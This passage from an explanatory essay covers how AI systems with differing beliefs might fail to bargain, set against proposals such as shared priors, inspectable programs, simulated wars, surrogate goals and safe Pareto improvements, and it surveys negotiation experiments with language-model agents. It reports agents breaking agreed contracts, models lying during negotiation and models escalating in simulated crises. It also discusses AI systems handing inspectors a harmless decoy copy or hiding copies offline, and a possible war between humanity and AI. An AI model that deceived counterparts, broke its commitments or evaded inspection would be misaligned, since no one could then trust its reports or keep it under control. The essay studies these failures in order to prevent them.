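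Further evidence may not remove the difference. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* gives an example in which one system, the Proposer, offers another, the Responder, a share of 100 points. If the Responder refuses, neither gets anything. The Proposer has watched the Responder refuse offers below 20 points and accept larger ones in many such games. The Responder may dislike unfair offers, want a reputation that will bring it better offers later, or both. Two explanations fit this behavior: dislike of unfairness accounts for 15 of the 20 points and reputation for 5, or dislike of unfairness accounts for 5 and reputation for 15.

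Now suppose the two play only once and both know it, so neither gains from building a reputation. The Responder will reject any offer below 15 points if the first explanation is right, and any offer below 5 if the second is. A Proposer that considers both explanations equally likely does best by offering 15 and keeping 85. A Proposer that gives the second explanation a probability of 90% expects slightly more from offering 5 (0.9 × 95 = 85.5 points) than from offering 15 (85 points). If the first explanation is right, the Responder rejects the offer of 5 and both get nothing.

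Both explanations predict the same behaviour in the earlier games, so the Proposer could watch a million of them without changing its probabilities. For the same reason, two observers who disagree about the explanation cannot bet on those games. They need to bet on a proxy event for which the explanations make different predictions, such as a game without a sequel.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that bargaining failures could occur even between AI systems that serve their developers faithfully, and that developers may be well placed to prevent them. Developers could, for instance, train their systems on the same records of past disputes, or instruct them to use an agreed probability in a certain kind of dispute.

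### A threat based on a mistake

Clifton illustrates the danger with a system called Threatener, which demands resources from another called Target. Suppose Threatener demands 20 points and threatens damage that would leave Target 100 points worse off. Carrying out the threat would be the worst outcome for both. Threatener may have committed itself to carrying it out if Target refuses, but Target cannot tell whether it has.

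If Target thinks the probability of a commitment is *p*, it expects to lose 100*p* points by refusing. It therefore gives in if *p* is above 20%. A committed Threatener makes the threat only if it expects Target to give in, so its decision depends on its estimate of *p*.

| Target's probability that the threat is real | Threatener's estimate of that probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | Target gives in and loses 20 points |
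| 10% | 10% | Threatener makes no threat |
| 30% | 10% | Threatener makes no threat |
| 10% | 30% | Target refuses and Threatener carries out the threat |

In general, if Target would lose *g* points by giving in and *L* points from the damage, a committed Threatener carries out the threat when Target's probability is below *g*/*L* but Threatener estimates that it is above *g*/*L*.

The disaster happens because Threatener is mistaken about what Target believes. Disagreement alone would not cause it. In the second row, a committed Threatener knows that its threat would be real and Target thinks this only 10% likely, but Threatener knows Target is doubtful and so makes no threat. Target cannot easily correct the mistake in the last row by announcing that its probability is 10%, because a Target whose probability was 30% would say the same to discourage the threat.

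If both systems use the same probability, and both know this, Threatener never has to carry out its threat. But this does not protect Target from extortion, as the first row shows.

### Agreeing on a rule in advance

Clifton lists three ways for developers to avoid such failures. They could build a single system together, coordinate on the full design of their separate systems, or agree only on the procedures their systems will use in the most dangerous disputes. The last option requires the least cooperation and would include a rule for setting a shared probability.

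Clifton suggests that developers agree on a measure of how well a probability fits the evidence both systems observed. In a dispute, both systems would then use the probability that fits best. Averaging the probabilities the systems report would not work, because Target would understate its own.

Suppose both have records of 20 similar threats that the target refused, and the threatener carried out 5 of them. Under average squared error, the best-fitting probability is 25%, so Threatener makes its threat and Target gives in. Under average absolute error, the best-fitting probability is zero because most of the threats were empty, so Threatener expects a refusal and makes no threat. Either measure prevents the damage, but Target loses 20 points under the first, so developers who expect their system to receive threats will prefer the second.

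A and B could avoid war by adopting a rule that set both their estimates at 50%, but they would have to commit to it before they knew which dispute it would decide. The rule would lower the value each places on fighting from 60 points to 40, so they could divide the prize equally. Once the dispute has begun, however, each expects 60 points from war and only 50 under the rule, so neither will adopt it.

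In the comments on Clifton's post, a reader summarising it for the Alignment Newsletter objected that developers who could coordinate on priors might as well deploy a single system. One reply was that developers may be able to agree on a few important points without agreeing on everything. Separate systems also avoid a single point of failure and keep one developer from gaining too much power.

The same reader thought the underlying problem was that a system has too little information about its partner, and doubted that solutions designed for ideal reasoners would work in practice. The reply was that developers may need both to agree on priors where possible and to build systems that can cope with unfamiliar priors elsewhere.

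The reader also argued that two systems cannot both have complete beliefs about each other, because A's beliefs about B would have to include B's beliefs about A, and so on. Michael Dennis answered that such beliefs are well defined if both systems start from the same list of possibilities, even if they assign different probabilities to them. Clifton concedes in a footnote to the post that systems might not share even this list, since each may have a different idea of what game they are playing.

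### Programs that read each other

A shared rule is useless if a system can report one probability and act on another. To prevent this, the other side would have to inspect the system's internal workings.

Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how programs that can read each other's code could cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Each player submits a program that cooperates only if the other program is identical to it. Neither player gains by changing its program, because the other program would then stop cooperating. Similar programs might ensure that the loser of a bet pays, if each agreed to bet only after checking that the other would pay if it lost.

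*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to private information. Its example builds on Slantchev and Tarar's model, in which A thinks B is probably weak and offers it only 30 points, but a strong B expects 60 from war and will fight.

B could let A's inspectors see how strong its army is, but they would also find its one weak point. A knows only that the weak point is in one of two places. Suppose that if A attacked the right place, A would gain 10 points and B would lose 20, and that if A attacked the wrong one, A would lose 15. A will not guess, because guessing loses 2.5 points on average. After an inspection, A would attack the weak point, and B would end up with 60 − 20 = 40 points even if A then offered it 60. A strong B therefore refuses the inspection and goes to war.

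With conditional disclosure, B's program reveals its information only to a program that will leave the weak point alone and offer a strong B 65 points. If A submits such a program, A keeps 35 points instead of the 20 it would expect from fighting a strong B. If A submits any other program, B reveals nothing and acts to keep A's payoff low.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could secure against such punishment, including the efficient ones. But the theorem does not determine which of these outcomes the parties will choose, so A's program might offer 62 points while B's demands 75. The theorem also assumes a common prior, so it does not cover disagreements that would remain after full disclosure.

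The parties must also know that the programs they inspect are genuine. An AI system could hand over a harmless copy while a different version controlled its weapons, or hide other copies offline and activate them later. The copy might also recognise that it was being inspected and change its behaviour. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a file, but not that the file is the program in charge. A trusted third party could run both systems on its own servers, though it would still have to rule out copies elsewhere. Opening a program to inspection may also expose it to attack. More capable systems might become better both at proving that a copy is genuine and at faking one.

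### Simulated and small-scale wars

In an online discussion of Fearon's theory, one participant suggested that two AI systems on the brink of war could instead agree on a procedure that predicts the war's result, and commit to accepting its outcome. For example, they might simulate the war, or fight it in only 1% of the universe. Another participant replied that if the systems know too little about each other to reach a bargain, they may also know too little to agree on the procedure.

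This objection is strongest when the problem is private information. An accurate simulation requires information about each side's strength, so a weak system that has been bluffing will refuse to take part. A strong system may also refuse, to protect its weak point. It might accept if disclosure were conditional, and refusal would then be a sign of weakness.

If the systems have different priors and no secrets, both have a reason to accept a simulation with the same odds as the war, because it is worth 70 points to each, 10 more than the war. But they must agree on what goes into the simulation. If they disagree about whether A's untried weapon works, and the programmers compromise by giving it a 50% chance, each side will expect to win the simulation half the time, and both will prefer to fight. The simulation has to be able to test whether the weapon works, perhaps using physical laws that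 both sides accept.

A and B could simulate a war using the actual programs that would command their forces, which human armies can't do with their generals. If A and B disagree mainly about which program is the better commander, the simulation can settle the question. A small real war, unlike a simulation, doesn't require them to agree on assumptions, but its result may depend more on luck. After either procedure, the loser must still keep its commitment.

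### Bargaining without an equilibrium

Most game theory looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. Clifton's Threatener was not in equilibrium when it carried out its threat, because it had wrongly predicted Target's response. Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) does not assume equilibrium.

The model has two agents and two phases. In the first phase, each agent can commit to limits on how it will bargain, choose whether to learn about the other's commitments, or prepare in other ways, such as thinking more. This phase ends when each agent has chosen one program and knows the other's. In the second phase, the programs output their demands and the fallbacks they will use if bargaining fails. The agents divide the resource if the demands are compatible; otherwise, each carries out its fallback,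 which may be war.

A program can respond to the other program. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half.

Agents risk committing too early. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Verifying a commitment takes time, so each does this before seeing what the other has done. Their demands add up to 120%, like the fighting values of A and B, but here each system only has to believe that the other will give way, not that it would win a war.

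An agent could promise to lower its demand if the other agent has made an incompatible commitment, but the other agent might exploit this promise by demanding more. An agent could also refuse to look at the other's commitments, to show that those commitments cannot influence it. If both agents do this, each commits without knowing what the other has committed to.

DiGiovanni's model assumes that the agents have no private information and that all their commitments are credible, so it excludes both of Fearon's explanations for war. Conflict remains possible because the agents' beliefs about each other's commitments need not be well calibrated. The model can therefore easily include agents with different priors. It describes how they might fail to agree but does not estimate how often they would.

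### Safe Pareto improvements

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. The parties can adopt one without agreeing on a fair division or on who would win a fight.

In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AI systems, A and B, negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands a 50% share. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Each could add a clause to its program under which, if the other has the same clause and their demands still clash, both will try to seize control without using doomsday devices. Their demands stay the same, so neither loses bargaining power. Whatever each thinks its odds of winning are, both gain if they prefer some chance of success to certain destruction.

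A simulated war can be an improvement of this kind. Suppose A and B agree that the simulation has the same odds as the real war, whatever those are, and that it reduces each side's payoff by 1 point instead of 10. Each then expects to be 9 points better off, and neither needs to know what the other believes. With an ordinary wager on a proxy event, each side's expected gain depends on its beliefs about that event. A simulated war only requires the two sides to agree that the odds match, though this may be hard to establish.

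Another example is a *surrogate goal*, which could make the threat in Clifton's example harmless. Target's developer trains it to care about something worthless, such as an abandoned satellite, and to respond to threats against the satellite exactly as it would to threats of real damage. If destroying the satellite is slightly easier for Threatener than doing the damage, Threatener will threaten the satellite instead. Threatener may still misjudge Target's beliefs and carry out the threat, but the developer loses only the satellite. Target still loses 20 points whenever it gives in.

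The parties may still refuse such an arrangement. If failed negotiations become less harmful, an agent may demand more, much as an insured driver may take less care. B will want to know that A would have made the same demand if B had refused to take part. Even this may not be enough, because A might demand 60% from everyone, expecting most opponents to accept the safer procedure, when it would have demanded only 50% if it had known that B would refuse. The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt.

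*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that renegotiate when their default actions would lead to a bad outcome. The programs switch to a better outcome only if they all propose the same one. Otherwise, they carry out their defaults. According to DiGiovanni's agenda, the paper finds conditions under which every agent prefers to use such programs, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in to all the others' demands.

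Roughly, one of these conditions is that an agent must not expect that accepting the arrangement will make those who reject it bargain harder against the agent. So some agents may refuse a safe Pareto improvement because of their beliefs, even though agents with different priors can all benefit from it.

Developers could also rule out these arrangements by accident. For example, if they forbade an AI system to change its values without human approval, it couldn't adopt a surrogate goal when no human was available. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for this case. The Center on Long-Term Risk has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes plans to test whether models recommend commitments that would prevent such improvements.

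### Disagreement between humans and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to a possible war between humanity and AI systems that are roughly as powerful as we are and whose goals conflict with ours. Goldstein argues that the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win.

The odds of victory in a war between humans and AI would be hard to estimate. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, and biological weapons might have no effect on machines. AI systems also develop strategies in training that their designers do not understand, and they may behave unexpectedly in new situations.

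Goldstein accepts that both sides could find the odds of winning hard to estimate and still reach the same figure. But humans and AI systems may analyse evidence differently, and each may bluff. Many people may also assume that AI will always be docile, and so feel certain that humans would win.

In Goldstein's numerical example, war destroys 20% of the resources. If humans are certain they will win, they expect to get 80% of the total by fighting. An AI system that gives itself more than a 25% chance of winning expects to get more than the remaining 20%, so no fixed division can satisfy both.

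Different ways of analysing evidence do not always make war more likely. If each side overestimated the other's strength, there would be more room for agreement. The argument about docile AI gives a reason to expect overconfidence in humans, but no reason to expect it in AI systems.

Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities more carefully and designing AI systems to analyse information as humans do, which is a form of prior selection. A contest in defending computer networks could serve as a proxy event for a wager, but people who were certain that AI could not resist them might see no reason to bargain.

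### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have begun to test how language model agents negotiate, trade and bet. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to contingent contracts. In it, two agents negotiate a catering supply contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over several weeks. Prices vary, food spoils and some deliveries go missing, and only the supplier knows how likely these problems are.

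The agents reached good contracts when there was little uncertainty. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine model pairings agreed on contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. The agents also included clauses for changing circumstances only when the researchers prompted them to.

Sajja and colleagues found that agents then broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes, even though they had agreed to the terms voluntarily. Instructions or incentives to keep the contract lowered the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned considerably less. An agent that breaks a supply contract for extra profit might also refuse to pay after losing a bet.

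*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes a negotiation over a licence in which the parties disagree about whether an approval will come through. They can agree on a bonus that is due only if it does. The study tested 13 models in several scenarios and collected over 25,000 transcripts. Its main rankings measure each model's skill across the licence and other negotiations combined, so they don't show how often the bonus settled the disagreement.

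In another of its scenarios, a job negotiation, 23 pairs of business students achieved 87% of the largest possible joint gain on average. Pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96%, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents achieved 80%. With software that helped them track the negotiation and plan, GPT-5 reached 97% and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 90%. But some models lied often, at a rate that Zhu and colleagues put at about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2. This suggests that the other side should not rely on the beliefs such agents report.

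*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents that have private information with ideal Bayesian bargainers, who would agree within two rounds whenever both could gain. More capable models achieved more of the possible gain and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents wrote their own contracts, in forms ranging from formal code to ordinary language, and did poorly when their positions were unequal.

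*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds that language-model traders trade more when their forecasts of future prices differ more, as theories of speculative trade predict. These differences need not come from stable priors, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), agents who knew an asset's underlying value priced it close to that value, with much smaller bubbles than human traders typically produce. But *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that when buyers and sellers both call out prices, markets of AI agents settle at the competitive price less reliably than human markets do.

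Other researchers use bets to find out what models believe. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a model starts with a million units of play money and bets at even odds on whether six other models have answered questions correctly. It makes 150 bets in each of four rounds, staking 1 to 100,000 units on each bet. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), each agent can have its own prior. The agents learn from past payouts how much to stake, with the aim of combining their predictions into a better one.

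In a separate line of work, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) places leading models in simulated nuclear crises. It cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

None of these studies tests whether agents who disagree about who would win a fight will accept a wager instead. Researchers could test this with the 100-point dispute by telling one agent that A's weapon has a five in six chance of working, telling the other that it has a one in six chance, and letting each see what the other believes. The agents could then divide the points, fight or bet on a test of the weapon. Both should choose the bet, since each values it more than fighting. The researchers could then give the loser a chance to break the agreement.

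Such an experiment could ensure that neither agent had private information, which is difficult with people. But an agent that knew the researchers had assigned the two numbers at random would have no reason to trust its own number, by Hanson's argument about the origin of priors. Researchers could avoid this problem by using models that already disagreed because of their training, but it would then be harder to tell different priors from different evidence.
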